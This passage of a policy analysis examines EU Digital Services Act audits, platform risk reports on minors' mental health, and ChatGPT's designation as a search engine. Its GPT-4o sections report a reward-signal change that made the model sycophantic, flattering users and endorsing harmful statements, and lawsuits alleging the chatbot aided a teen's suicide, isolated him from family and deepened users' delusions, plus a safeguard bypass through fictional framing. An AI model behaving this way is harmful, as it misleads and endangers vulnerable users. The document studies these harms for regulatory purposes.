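In the 2024 round, every audit report except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement*, Albert (2025) reviewed what all 19 reports concluded on Articles 34 and 35. Most of these conclusions were positive or positive with comments, and only X received negative ones. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the audits, including those of Google Search (EY), Booking.com (Deloitte) and AliExpress (KPMG).

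In 2024, auditors reached no conclusion on how four services handled systemic risk: AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Commission was investigating all four. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG, advises auditors in many cases not to reach a conclusion on a duty while the Commission is investigating compliance with it. So when the Commission later accused TikTok and Meta of disregarding signs of compulsive use, no auditor had publicly said whether the companies' first risk assessments were adequate.

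### FTI's audit of X

FTI did not follow the coalition's advice. It reached conclusions on Articles 34 and 35 in 2024, even though the Commission had opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over systemic risk. Its audit is the best available example of an auditor judging a social network's risk assessment, and its method applies to mental well-being as much as to any other listed risk.

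FTI took its criterion from Article 34(2), which lists the systems and practices that a company must examine for their influence on the risks. According to Albert, FTI compared this list with X's documentation and found basic gaps on recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and the use of data. X told the auditors that it had assessed the risks from its use of data separately, but it could not produce that assessment. FTI counted the gaps as non-compliance.

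FTI also objected that X had listed its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy only as a safeguard, and expected X to consider it as a source of risk too. The policy leaves more borderline posts online but limits how widely they spread. Under such a policy, a post that makes extreme fasting look admirable might reach fewer people but still be available to a girl with an eating disorder who looks for it.

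FTI reached negative conclusions on Article 34(2) and Article 35(1). It reached no conclusion on the duty to keep supporting documents because it could not verify that X had kept them, or even produced them.

This audit was the harshest of the round on systemic risk, yet Albert classifies the failures it found as procedural. An auditor could establish all of them by reading files and asking for missing ones. To judge the substance of X's treatment of mental well-being, FTI would have needed to know, for example, how often the recommender system showed self-harm posts to vulnerable users, and whether this changed after X introduced a safeguard.

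X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on Articles 34 and 35, citing in its implementation report the Commission's open investigation and the uncertain meaning of the law. For the next round, it replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, and BDO withheld its conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating. KPMG notes that X received a negative overall opinion in 2025 because of the number of open investigations, although it had no negative conclusion on any single duty. This seems inconsistent with the regulation, which allows a negative overall opinion only if there is at least one negative conclusion.

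### What the risk reports contain

TikTok's 2025 report deals with mental health mostly under "online engagement risks", a part of its chapter on youth safety. It describes many safeguards, including a screen-time dashboard, an evening "wind down" feature, limits on notifications to minors, and a tool that lets parents block the app at set times. Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, looked for evidence that these safeguards work and found mostly totals, such as the 2,619,937 people in the EU who had filtered out particular words or hashtags by March 2025.

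TikTok could have made this figure useful by adding how many of these people were minors, what they were trying to avoid, and whether they saw less of it afterwards. TikTok also reports that it removed 20,766 videos in nine months under its suicide and self-harm policy after users flagged them, but it doesn't give the number of people who had watched them before they were removed.

Meta arranges its 2025 reports on Facebook and Instagram differently, dividing the risks into 22 "problem areas", such as bullying or restricted goods, that match how it organises its teams. It treats mental well-being as a concern that cuts across several of these areas. This may help Meta to assign work, but Chapman and Steinberg object that it does not clearly link product design to risk. The scheme is built mainly around kinds of bad content and behaviour, so it has no obvious place for a teenager who watches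 harmless reels until three in the morning.

Google's 2026 report comes closest to covering the harms that chatbots may cause. Scott and Jahangir found that Google had added risks from people's use of AI to think about suicide and self-harm, as well as signs of unhealthy relationships with chatbots. These roughly match suicidal crises and emotional dependence. But recognising a risk commits a company to little if it does not also publish how common the problem is. X's 2026 report, by contrast, treats fake intimate images mostly as something people make elsewhere and bring to X, though it acknowledges that AI makes them cheaper to produce. The Commission is investigating X's own chatbot, Grok, over such images.

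KPMG thinks the companies' risk frameworks matured in 2025, but the civil liberties group Liberties compared the 2024 and 2025 reports and found no meaningful change in how companies describe and address threats to elections and public debate. Both may be right, since a company can write better procedures without learning anything new about its users.

The European Board for Digital Services (2026) adopted its second yearly overview of systemic risks on 1 July 2026. The overview covers documents that 25 services sent to regulators between February 2025 and February 2026. The Board also drew on research, civil society and national authorities, and included risks that companies had left out if several independent experts had corroborated them. It names recommender systems built to maximise engagement as a possible cause of compulsive use, and mentions concerns about how AI chatbots affect minors'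 mental well-being.

The Board did not judge whether any company complied, and it did not try to count harm that had occurred. Under the DSA, it is supposed to identify best practices, but the second overview, like the first, only describes measures that companies report, such as turning off autoplay for minors by default. The second overview warns readers not to treat these measures as even "good" practices.

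### The internal documents in the US cases

More informative figures have come from American court cases. School districts, families and more than 40 state attorneys general are among the plaintiffs in hundreds of ongoing claims against social media companies, many over harm to minors. These cases have made public some of the companies' internal studies and messages, which Chapman and Steinberg compared with the 2025 risk reports of TikTok and Meta.

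TikTok's internal studies found that 19% of users aged 13 to 15, and 25% of those aged 16 and 17, were active between midnight and five in the morning. According to another document, users TikTok believed to be under 15 spent an average of 1.74 hours a day on the app. A tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent more than four hours a day on it. TikTok labelled use of more than six hours a day "objective harmful usage".

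The company had also measured how its safeguards affected use. Before approving new screen-time tools, its leadership limited how much they could reduce use, accepting a 5% drop among groups such as minors and excessive users. For a teenager who spends four hours a day on TikTok, that is 12 minutes. Staff then ran A/B tests, in which some users get a feature and others do not. According to an expert for the plaintiffs, the tools reduced minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends.

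The 10-minute figure is the kind of result a risk report should contain. It suggests that the tools had a real but small effect, and the 5% limit helps explain why it was small. TikTok presented screen-time management as an important safeguard in its reports to the EU but gave neither figure. An internal document also expressed doubt that minors have the self-control to limit their own screen time, which is a serious objection to relying on voluntary tools.

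Meta had comparable information. It correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use a break reminder they had to switch on themselves. Across the two companies, very few minors used the main safety tools, often fewer than 2%. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *What US Lawsuits Reveal About Platform Design That DSA Reports Don’t* (February 2026) draws the same contrast and finds that the EU reports list many safeguards but contain very little about the level of risk or whether the safeguards work.

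Much of this evidence comes from the plaintiffs and the experts they hired, and the companies say they have not yet had a full chance to present their side. Many of the figures are undated, some cover only the United States, and some are older than the tools described in the 2025 reports. Two of the absolute numbers also conflict. According to one document, nearly 9 million American minors spent more than 3.5 hours a day on TikTok. According to another, 10 million users spent more than six hours, and Chapman and Steinberg presume that these were American minors too. Both figures cannot be true of the same group, because everyone above six hours is also above 3.5. Since TikTok placed six hours at the 99th percentile, 10 million people would imply about a billion users, so the second figure is more likely to be worldwide.

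None of this weakens the main finding that the companies can measure night-time use and the effect of a safeguard, and have done so. An auditor making the before-and-after comparison set out in the audit regulation would have good reason to ask for TikTok's A/B tests, and TikTok would have to provide them.

### Paid auditors and missing benchmarks

Critics worry that auditors will be lenient with the companies that pay them. X's change of auditor is the best evidence for this, and Albert asks whether companies have already captured the system. He also points out that the British regulator had just fined BDO £6.5 million for faking audit evidence over several years, in a matter unrelated to X. But the DSA does not require a company to keep the same auditor, and other EU audit rules require companies to change firms periodically to protect independence.

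The results do not suggest that payment alone makes auditors timid. Pornhub's auditor, FTI, criticised it two years running. Wikipedia also kept its auditor, and its share of negative conclusions rose from zero in 2024 to the highest of any service in 2025. In the same round, auditors gave 43% of services a negative conclusion on Article 16(5), which requires a platform to promptly tell people who report content what it decided and how they can contest the decision. The figure was 9% for Article 35(1), which requires platforms to reduce systemic risks. The Commission's cases against TikTok, Meta and Temu make it hard to believe that companies are better at reducing systemic risks than at sending notices.

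A better explanation is that an auditor can check a notice against a clear rule, while nobody has defined an adequate assessment of mental health risk. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises the use of compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined themselves. KPMG, one of the auditors, partly agrees. It attributes the many comments on Articles 34 and 35 to how broadly and subjectively these articles can be read, and says more guidance is needed.

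Under the Commission's audit regulation, auditors must design their methods without influence from the company, may criticise its benchmarks, and should consult official guidelines and the yearly overviews from the European Board for Digital Services. But the Board states that nothing in its overview is guidance on complying with Articles 34 and 35. On compulsive use, the overview describes what companies say they do and doesn't set a standard for auditors to apply.

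Published guidelines can change how companies assess risks to children. In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on protecting minors under Article 28. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies compared their own practices with them in the 2026 reports, which they had not done the year before. Snapchat added two risks to its assessment, one of which was the recruitment of children into crime. However, Article 28 applies to online platforms, and the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a search engine.

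Other critics object that auditors check procedures instead of results, a pattern Albert found throughout the first round. At least three audits, for example, recommended clearer internal rules on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but none of the three said that a particular feature should have had one. KPMG also found that reports disclosed their testing methods inconsistently, so it is not always clear how auditors reached their conclusions. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined the audits of 19 services and found significant problems in how auditors had checked even the companies' transparency practices, which are easier to verify than an effect on someone's mood.

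The regulation is stricter than this practice because it requires auditors to judge whether safeguards are effective. Auditors could therefore do much more without a change in the law, but they would need people who can evaluate psychological evidence and a company willing to hire them.

The withheld conclusions are harder to defend. Auditors argue that the Commission may hold important evidence they have not seen. Albert suspects that they also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. He cites the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that the DSA allows such refusals. In December 2025 the Commission had still not formally addressed the issue. It regards audits as one source of information among several, so it can investigate without them, but the public cannot see its files. If the Commission opened a case over how ChatGPT responds to suicidal users, an auditor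 following the coalition's advice would probably withhold its conclusion on that risk until the case was over.

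## GPT-4o: the evidence that a chatbot can harm mental health

An auditor can judge a risk assessment of ChatGPT only against what is known about the harm the chatbot may do. Much of that evidence concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in May 2024. OpenAI has explained in some detail how one update to GPT-4o went wrong, bereaved families and former users have sued over the model, and researchers have tested it in a large randomised trial.

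### The April 2025 update

OpenAI updates a model like GPT-4o by training it further, first on good answers written by people or other models. The model then answers many prompts, and OpenAI scores these answers with a set of reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and their relative weights affect how the model behaves.

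OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the April update changed this balance. The company added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that the model also endorsed harmful statements.

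Users who give a thumbs-up are directly stating what they want, which is the kind of signal the Commission wants TikTok's feed to follow. But a chatbot trained on these ratings may learn to please. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. People rate an answer within seconds, long before they know whether it was good for them.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. Its automated evaluations of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers, who talk to each model before release, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the good evaluation and A/B test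 results and released the model.

The release began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and its A/B tests looked good. It added sycophancy tests to its launch process, said it would give more weight to expert testers, and planned to let some volunteers try certain models early. It also admitted that it had not fully recognised how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. In a later update on its mental health work, OpenAI described new tests that simulate long conversations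 on the subject, which may reveal gradual drift that tests of single answers miss.

OpenAI might not have assessed this update under the DSA's rule on pre-launch assessments, because it expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. A company that sincerely expects a change to be minor has little reason to assess it first, though in this case some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The yearly assessment would therefore have to examine how the company decides which updates are minor.

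OpenAI kept the older version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT until August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o. So many users protested that it restored the model for paying subscribers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, again despite protests from people who felt they were losing a friend. The protests are good evidence that users had become attached to the model, but weaker evidence of emotional dependence, because a protester might have been neglecting her family for the chatbot or might just have liked how it wrote. Losing the model could itself distress users who did depend on it, so a company ought to assess that risk too before it retires a model.

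### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam, who was 16, had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. He killed himself on 11 April 2025. The parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and helped him draft a suicide note. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their claim that it systematically isolated him from the people he loved. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages but the company did nothing.

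OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its answer to the court in November 2025, it argued that Adam had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). It also said he got around its safeguards by pretending his questions were about a fictional character, and had obtained information about suicide elsewhere.

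Much of what both sides say could be true. A chatbot can tell a boy a hundred times to call a crisis line and still write something dangerous in between. A boy who was already suicidal may have been the user who most needed a safe answer.

Adam died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so the Raines' case is about GPT-4o as OpenAI normally ran it. OpenAI has acknowledged that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April 2025. This could matter in court because the plaintiffs will want to show what the company knew.

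Two groups that represent people harmed by technology, Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center, filed seven more suits on 6 November 2025. Four concern suicides. The other three come from people who say that GPT-4o drew them into delusions. The harms that survivors claim include involuntary commitment, debt and damage to their professional reputations. The five people whose deaths were at issue by then, including Adam, were between 16 and 48 years old, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

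In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman from Connecticut, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Her son had killed her and then himself. The estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). If this is true, a chatbot can endanger people who have never used it. The DSA's wording on "the person's physical and mental well-being" is not limited to users.

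A California court coordinated twelve of the cases in February 2026 (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). Their number had risen to 33 by 1 December 2026 (The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026)). The cases are still at an early stage. Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)), and none of the cases is known to have reached a verdict.

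OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, which would free it from the stricter rules on defective products. The plaintiffs reply that design choices, such as favouring emotional intimacy over safety, are defects like those of any other product. This dispute could decide many of the American cases, but classifying ChatGPT as a service would not help OpenAI under the DSA, which regulates services.

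In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. The states cite the products' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged and make them dependent. It is generally easier to prove that a company made misleading statements than that its chatbot caused a particular death, because the first claim depends on what the company said and knew.

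One of the private suits that month concerned Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father told KQED that ChatGPT had led the boy to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026). According to Tech Justice Law (2026), the plaintiffs say that he was healthy, that he had no history of mental illness, and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. These claims bear on OpenAI's defence in the Raine case, which relies on earlier risk factors. The case also bears on whether the problem ended with GPT-4o. The lawsuit dates the first suicidal messages to late March 2026, more than a month after OpenAI retired that model, so they must have gone to a later one.

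A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). It is hard to show that ChatGPT made his condition worse, because bipolar disorder can cause delusions without a chatbot and nobody can know what would have happened if he hadn't used it.

The lawsuits also cannot show how common such harm is. Lawyers choose the strongest cases, and people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide have no reason to sue.

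### The four-week trial

The best controlled evidence on GPT-4o is a trial by researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of talking to ChatGPT with three kinds of topic. People used text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice. Some chose their own topics, some got a personal one each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and others got an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

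The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences. They then estimated how the final scores varied with voice, topic and daily time, adjusting for each person's starting score. The table gives some of the estimated differences in score (regression coefficients). For daily time, the coefficient is the difference associated with each additional unit of time.

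| Outcome and scale | More daily time (not randomised) | Engaging voice instead of text (randomised) | Personal instead of free topics (randomised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness, 1 to 4 | +0.03 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Contact with people, 0 to 5 | −0.05 | +0.03, not statistically significant | None reported |
| Emotional dependence, 1 to 5 | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| Problematic use, 1 to 5 | +0.04 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

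People who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end of the trial, saw less of other people and were more dependent on the chatbot. This is the trial's most worrying result, but the researchers did not assign how much time people spent with the chatbot, so it is only a correlation. The randomised comparisons show small differences, some in an unexpected direction. People assigned the engaging voice were slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those assigned text. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence, and among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with greater dependence. The trial therefore gives regulators little reason to assume that warm voices and intimate topics are the main danger.

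Even these comparisons need some care, because the researchers adjusted them for daily usage time, which the voice itself affected. People talked for 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. If a voice does harm by keeping people talking, the adjustment removes part of that harm from the estimate. Fang and colleagues also found that the apparent advantages of voice faded at higher levels of use.

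On average, participants ended the four weeks slightly less lonely but also with slightly less contact with others. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as holidays or the season, caused either change. The researchers cite earlier studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness in the short term and may have helped to prevent suicide. An average change close to zero could therefore hide the fact that the chatbot helped some people and harmed others.

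The sample limits what the trial can show about serious harm. Participants were 40 years old on average, and most had never used a companion chatbot. They talked to ChatGPT for little more than five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. Their emotional dependence was low early on, at 1.45 out of 5 after the first week. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of its users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, a group of 981 people would contain, on average, fewer than one such person. The trial also came out in March 2025, a month before the sycophantic update.

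The trial's methods may be as useful for a risk assessment as its results. The researchers ran automated classifiers over more than 300,000 messages to detect particular behaviours. The engaging voice, for example, ignored signs that a user was uncomfortable or needed space in about 14% of its messages, compared with 3% for text. OpenAI's staff helped to develop this kind of analysis, so the company could hardly argue to an auditor that its chatbot's behaviour towards users can't be measured.

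### Correlation and cause

There is good evidence that individual people came to harm while using ChatGPT. The deaths are real, and OpenAI's answer in the Raine case relies on the chat history, so the parties dispute what the conversations did to Adam, not whether they took place. The trial supports a link between heavy use and distress, though its participants used the chatbot fairly lightly and for one month. There is much less evidence that a chatbot's design causes harm across the population. The April update shows that a change in training can make a model behave worse towards everyone at once, but OpenAI has not published any measurement of how those few days affected users' mental health.

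Reverse causation is the main obstacle. Loneliness may lead people to talk to a chatbot more, which would produce the same correlation as a chatbot that makes people lonely. Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start of the study, which deals with the simplest version of this problem but not with events that make people lonelier during the study. For example, a woman whose partner leaves her in the second week may grow lonelier and spend her evenings with ChatGPT. She would then appear in the data as a heavy user whose loneliness had increased. The influence may also run both ways, if she then turns down invitations because the chatbot is easier company.

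Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning people to use a chatbot more, less or not at all, and following them for several months. They could not ethically give suicidal people a sycophantic model, but OpenAI already has much of what it would need to study less extreme effects. It tests new models on a small share of users before release and records their ratings, preferences and patterns of use. If it also asked users of the new and old models about their mood and contact with friends, and kept asking for some months, it could learn whether one model left people worse off than the other. The abrupt release and withdrawal of the April update was a natural experiment, though a few days is a short time to see any effect on loneliness.

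### Foreseeable risk and proof in court

In a civil case over a death, the family generally has to show that the defendant's conduct or product was, more likely than not, a substantial factor in that death. Evidence of a chatbot's average effect on users helps only a little. Even if a good experiment showed that sycophancy raised the risk of a suicidal crisis by a tenth, most crises among users would have happened anyway, and the court would still have to decide whether sycophancy was a substantial factor in this particular death.

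Article 34 of the DSA requires much less, since a foreseeable effect is enough. If a flaw in the model pushed one user in 100,000 into a crisis, that would be 5,000 people among 500 million weekly users. A trial the size of the MIT one would almost certainly miss the effect.

By this standard, the evidence on GPT-4o is already enough to require a serious assessment. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that sycophantic behaviour can raise safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, so in January 2027 it can hardly call these risks unforeseeable. The allegations in the lawsuits are unproven, but they indicate how severe the harm might be and which kinds of conversation to test. Heavy use is correlated with dependence, so the company has reason to find out which came first.

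Some claims in the American cases come closer to this standard. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause a separate wrongful death case against OpenAI (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). The plaintiffs' claim that the company failed to warn users depends on which risks it knew about, and they must still prove that the missing warning mattered. But a DSA risk assessment that described the danger in detail could become evidence of what OpenAI knew, so the company has a reason to word the assessment cautiously.

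The evidence is weaker on what OpenAI should change. OpenAI has good reason to test every update for sycophancy, since testing takes little effort and few users would miss the flattery. Limiting how long adults may talk to ChatGPT would be much harder to justify, because long use may be a symptom of distress rather than a cause, and some of those users may have nobody else to talk to.

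## ChatGPT's designation as a very large search engine

The Commission brought ChatGPT into the DSA's top tier because it searches the web, but most of the harm alleged against GPT-4o arose in conversations about users' own lives. How much OpenAI must do about suicidal crises or delusions therefore depends on whether the designation also covers conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web.

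### From user figures to designation

Article 3(j) of the DSA defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites or all websites in a particular language. Users can search on any subject by keyword, voice request, phrase "or other input". The service must return results "in any format in which information related to the requested content can be found", according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. A written answer can therefore count as a result, just as a list of links can.

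At least every six months, OpenAI must publish the number of people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search feature. The monthly average was 11.2 million in an early count and 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. On 22 October 2025 OpenAI reported 120.4 million, nearly three times the threshold for designation, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*.

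The Commission then took more than ten months to decide. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it had to judge large language models on a "case-by-case basis", GDN Online reported. On 2 February 2026, Virkkunen told members of the European Parliament that the Commission aimed to finish in the first quarter of the year, according to *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (Stieffatre, 2026). But the Commission was still assessing the matter in late April, when OpenAI reported a new average of about 159 million users, according to *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026).

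OpenAI's own figures were far above the threshold throughout, so the delay was presumably over ChatGPT's legal category. If the Commission had met its target, the extra duties would have started by the end of July 2026 instead of January 2027. Even then, they would not have covered GPT-4o, which OpenAI had retired in February.

In a very short public explanation, the Commission described ChatGPT as an AI system that responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and concluded that it is "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". The legal scholar Tobias Mast noted in Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026) that the Commission had not published the decision itself by 3 September. In February, a Commission source had told Stieffatre that ChatGPT is like a search engine because it can send users to a website if they ask. The source added that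 the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network.

### Is ChatGPT a search engine?

ChatGPT is easy to classify as a search engine when it searches the web. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) points out that it finds information across the web and can link to its sources, and that users can make it their browser's default search engine. The definition only requires access to all websites "in principle", so blocking by some publishers need not rule ChatGPT out, and Google does not index every page either. The paper also cites a recital of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which describes one possible form of search engine as a chatbot that searches the web and combines the results into one answer.

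Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) cites the Commission's December 2025 decision to fine X as a precedent. In that decision, the Commission took a "functional approach" to the word "provider", putting substance over formal classification. The same approach would favour classifying a service as a search engine if it works like one. No court had applied Article 3(j) to generative AI when the article appeared in February.

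The main objection is that intermediaries handle other people's content, while ChatGPT generates its own. Marco Bassini of Tilburg University argues in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* that the law assumes an intermediary is essentially neutral towards the content, and that a chatbot's role may be closer to an editor's. In *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?* (Jahangir, 2025), Joan Barata, a law professor in Porto, doubts that ChatGPT fits any of the DSA's three basic kinds of intermediary, which transmit information, store it temporarily to speed up transmission, or host it for users. He also thinks that only some of its features are search in a strict sense.

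Lorente and Gardhouse answer that ChatGPT hosts content from its users, including prompts and "custom GPTs", which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions. Many custom GPTs are open to any registered user, so the two researchers consider that part of ChatGPT an online platform. If they are right, the DSA's Article 28 on protecting minors would apply to a custom GPT that a user has set up as a therapist, for example. But the Commission has not designated ChatGPT as a platform, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people use custom GPTs.

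Calling the whole chatbot a platform would have had a drawback, because platforms have a "safe harbour" and are generally not liable for illegal content that users upload. According to Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, the platform label would have implied that a model's output is third-party material and might have given OpenAI this protection. The duty to assess risks is separate from liability for content, so the safe harbour does not affect what Article 34 requires.

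The Commission's classification seems sound for answers based on a web search. OpenAI did not contest the "hybrid" description, according to Olaizola Rosenblat, although Amazon and Zalando had challenged their designations in court. The objections from Bassini and Barata matter more for everything else ChatGPT does.

### A conversation without a search

According to MLex, a group of European lawmakers asked the Commission in December 2025 whether ChatGPT's search and conversation functions were one service or two, and whether treating them as two would leave gaps in the law. The answer could affect whether OpenAI must assess the risk of dangerous replies that ChatGPT writes without looking anything up, such as a reply to a user who says her family would be better off without her.

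On the narrow reading, the designation covers only search, and the reply to the woman falls outside it. Stan takes this view, writing that the designation covers "the part that retrieves" and leaves out "the part that talks". This reading has two main grounds. First, OpenAI counted only users of search, who are a fraction of ChatGPT's users in the EU. Second, as Vermeulen and Lemoine note, the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging service.

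Neither ground is very strong. The user count determines which services face the extra duties, but Article 34 determines which risks they must assess, and it doesn't limit these to risks for the counted users. The comparison with Snapchat is also imperfect, because sending private messages from one person to another is a different activity from showing posts to the public, whereas ChatGPT answers in the same window whether or not it searches.

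The narrow reading would also be awkward to apply. If the woman then asked for a crisis line in her town and ChatGPT searched for one, that answer would be covered, but the reply to her next message might not be. ChatGPT searches automatically for some messages and not others, so the law's coverage would change whenever OpenAI adjusted how readily it searches. Whether ChatGPT searches has little to do with how much danger the woman is in, and she would have no reason to notice the difference.

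A second reading relies on Article 34(1), which requires a company to assess risks from its service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a related system of ChatGPT's search engine. In October 2025, the Commission similarly told Jahangir that a large language model could come under the DSA "if it is integrated into a service that is designated". Under this reading, OpenAI would have to assess the reply to the woman even if her message was not a search.

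OpenAI could object that a system is "related" only to the extent that it helps the search engine work. The rules would then cover the language model when it writes up search results, but not when it comforts someone. Even so, OpenAI would have to look for flaws in the model that affect search answers, and some of these would also endanger the woman. A sycophantic model might agree too readily with her gloomy view of herself, and might also pick web pages that support another user's belief that he should stop taking his medication. Vermeulen and Lemoine likewise expect Article 34 to allow a broader look at how ChatGPT works, even if the chat function does not count as a related system.

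On the broad reading, ChatGPT as a whole is the search engine. The Commission's statement supports this reading, since the Commission said that ChatGPT itself qualifies, not its search feature. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. Under this reading, the reply to the woman would be part of how the designated service works, and the Commission could require measures against the risk. Bassini suggests these might include emergency mechanisms for users in immediate danger, though he considers it an open question whether the Commission will apply the DSA to all of ChatGPT.

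Lorente and Gardhouse offer a theoretical basis for the broad reading, arguing that a model absorbs much of the internet during training and draws on it to answer questions, much as a search engine draws on its index. They admit that nobody can trace this knowledge to particular sources. The argument works reasonably well for a question about a drug's side effects, but the woman says that she wants to die and has not asked for any information. Counting her message as a search would require a very loose definition of the term.

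The related-system reading is the most convincing of the three because it covers her conversation without treating it as a search, though the EU courts could reject it. Even so, OpenAI would take a considerable risk by leaving plain chat out of its assessment, because the Commission has already fined Temu solely for an inadequate assessment.

### Private conversations and systemic risk

Even if the DSA covers plain chat, OpenAI might argue that harm in a private conversation is not systemic, because only the user sees the reply. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that Recital 84 of the DSA names algorithmic amplification as a driver of systemic risk, and a private reply is not amplified in this sense.

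But the conversations have a common cause, because the same model, with the same training and safeguards, generates the replies in very many of them. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o, for example, affected conversations throughout the service within days. A telephone company's customers may also say terrible things to each other, but the company's network does not generate their words.

The wording of Article 34 also fits mental health harm from chatbots, because it does not require that people harm each other or see the same content. Even a rare failure can have the large-scale effects that the European Board for Digital Services associates with systemic risk. Among 185.6 million monthly users in the EU, a failure that seriously harmed one in a million each month would affect about 186 people a month.

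The risk has to stem from the service or its use. The number of victims alone would not show this, since some users of any large service will be in crisis for unrelated reasons. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a press investigation into a case in which ChatGPT reinforced a man's delusions and encouraged him to stop taking prescribed medication and use more ketamine. One such case could be an anomaly. But if OpenAI's testers got similar advice in, say, one in fifty simulated conversations with delusional users, the company would have found a problem with the model itself, and it would be hard to deny that the risk was systemic.

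### OpenAI's timetable

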